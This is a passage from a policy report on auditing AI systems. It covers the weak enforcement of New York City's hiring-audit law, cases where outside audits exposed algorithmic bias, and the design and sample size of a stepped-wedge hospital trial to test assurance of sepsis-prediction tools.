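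Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. That figure assumes the missing applicants all belong to one group, which the researchers accept is unlikely. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

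Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law, covering the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

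Nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination. Researchers don't know which employers use the tools, have no comparable figures from before the law, and can't follow individual applicants. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees, which might provide some of the missing information.

Evidence from hiring applies only partly to the other sectors. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Lenders likewise never learn whether the borrowers they refused would have repaid, so New York's experience with hiring audits is probably more relevant to credit than to medicine. New York's law also has weaknesses that a health regulator needn't copy, such as letting employers decide whether they are covered and setting no pass mark. Its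 failure is therefore evidence against audits that companies can easily avoid, but much weaker evidence against a local test with published counts.

### AI audits and later harm

No study published by early December 2026 seems to link AI audits or certificates to later errors, complaints or injuries. The available evidence is mostly cases in which an audit exposed a fault and somebody then changed the system.

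*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes several cases in which outsiders found bias in AI systems. IBM improved its algorithms and released more diverse training data after outside researchers found bias. Twitter users noticed in 2020 that its software for cropping photographs tended to favour white faces over Black ones. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, gave outside auditors data and documents about an algorithm it used to check student grants. The auditors found that the algorithm had a discriminatory effect, and affected students later got redress.

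Of the three cases, DUO comes closest to showing that an audit benefited the people harmed, although the audit came after the damage. None of the cases can show how often audits help. People write about audits that uncover a scandal, and seldom about those that find nothing or that a company ignores. Successes may also go unreported, because a company that fixes a fault before launch has little reason to publicise it.

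Lee and colleagues' study of recalled AI devices doesn't fill the gap, because it didn't compare audited with unaudited products.

### A trial in which hospitals take turns

Researchers could test assurance directly with a stepped-wedge trial, in which hospitals start receiving it in random order. All the hospitals would already use the same sepsis tool, so that the trial would measure the benefit of having somebody check the tool rather than the benefit of having it.

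Every three months, a randomly chosen quarter of the hospitals would start the assurance programme. An outside assessor would test the tool on local records, adjust the alert threshold, make the supplier fix any serious faults and check the results regularly. After fifteen months, the researchers would compare death rates before and after each hospital started, and use the hospitals that had not yet started to adjust for seasonal effects such as flu.

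Anyone measuring whether a sepsis tool reduces deaths would have to decide which patients to count using only information recorded before the tool could raise an alert. If they counted everyone diagnosed with sepsis, a better tool could lower the death rate in that group by finding more of the mild cases, without saving anybody. One option is to count all adults who arrive with an infection and early signs of organ trouble.

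Suppose 15% of these patients die and the researchers hope to detect a fall to 13.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that randomised individual patients would need:

patients per group = 7.85 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.135 × 0.865) ÷ (0.15 − 0.135)² ≈ 8,500

Randomising whole hospitals requires more patients than randomising individuals, because patients in the same hospital share staff and routines. If differences between hospitals account for about 1% of the variation in deaths, and each hospital has 50 eligible patients a month, the trial needs roughly 70 to 90 hospitals and 50,000 to 70,000 patients. A trial that large would be possible, especially if the researchers could count deaths using existing records.

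The main obstacle to detecting an effect is that it may be much smaller. Suppose assurance leads the tool to flag an extra 200 of every 1,000 patients. In the Michigan study of Epic's first model, doctors had already given prompt antibiotics in about 78% of the cases the tool caught. At that rate, only 44 of the 200 would get treatment sooner. If this cut their risk of dying from 15% to 10%, it would save about two lives per 1,000 patients. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 3,000 hospitals.

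When Ho and colleagues designed a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that the trial would have had difficulty detecting even a 20% fall.

A trial that measured how soon patients get antibiotics would need far fewer hospitals. But faster treatment is a measure of performance and might not save lives, particularly if staff also give antibiotics to more people who don't need them. The researchers could instead start with hospitals where a quick check of old records shows the tool performing badly, since assurance has the most to improve there. The result would apply only to similar hospitals.

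An accreditor or regulator could run a much larger trial than a university could. If the Joint Commission began requiring local tests of sepsis tools, for instance, it wouldn't have enough assessors to visit every hospital in the first year. It could choose the first hospitals by lot, and researchers could use Medicare records to compare deaths at those hospitals with deaths at the ones still waiting.
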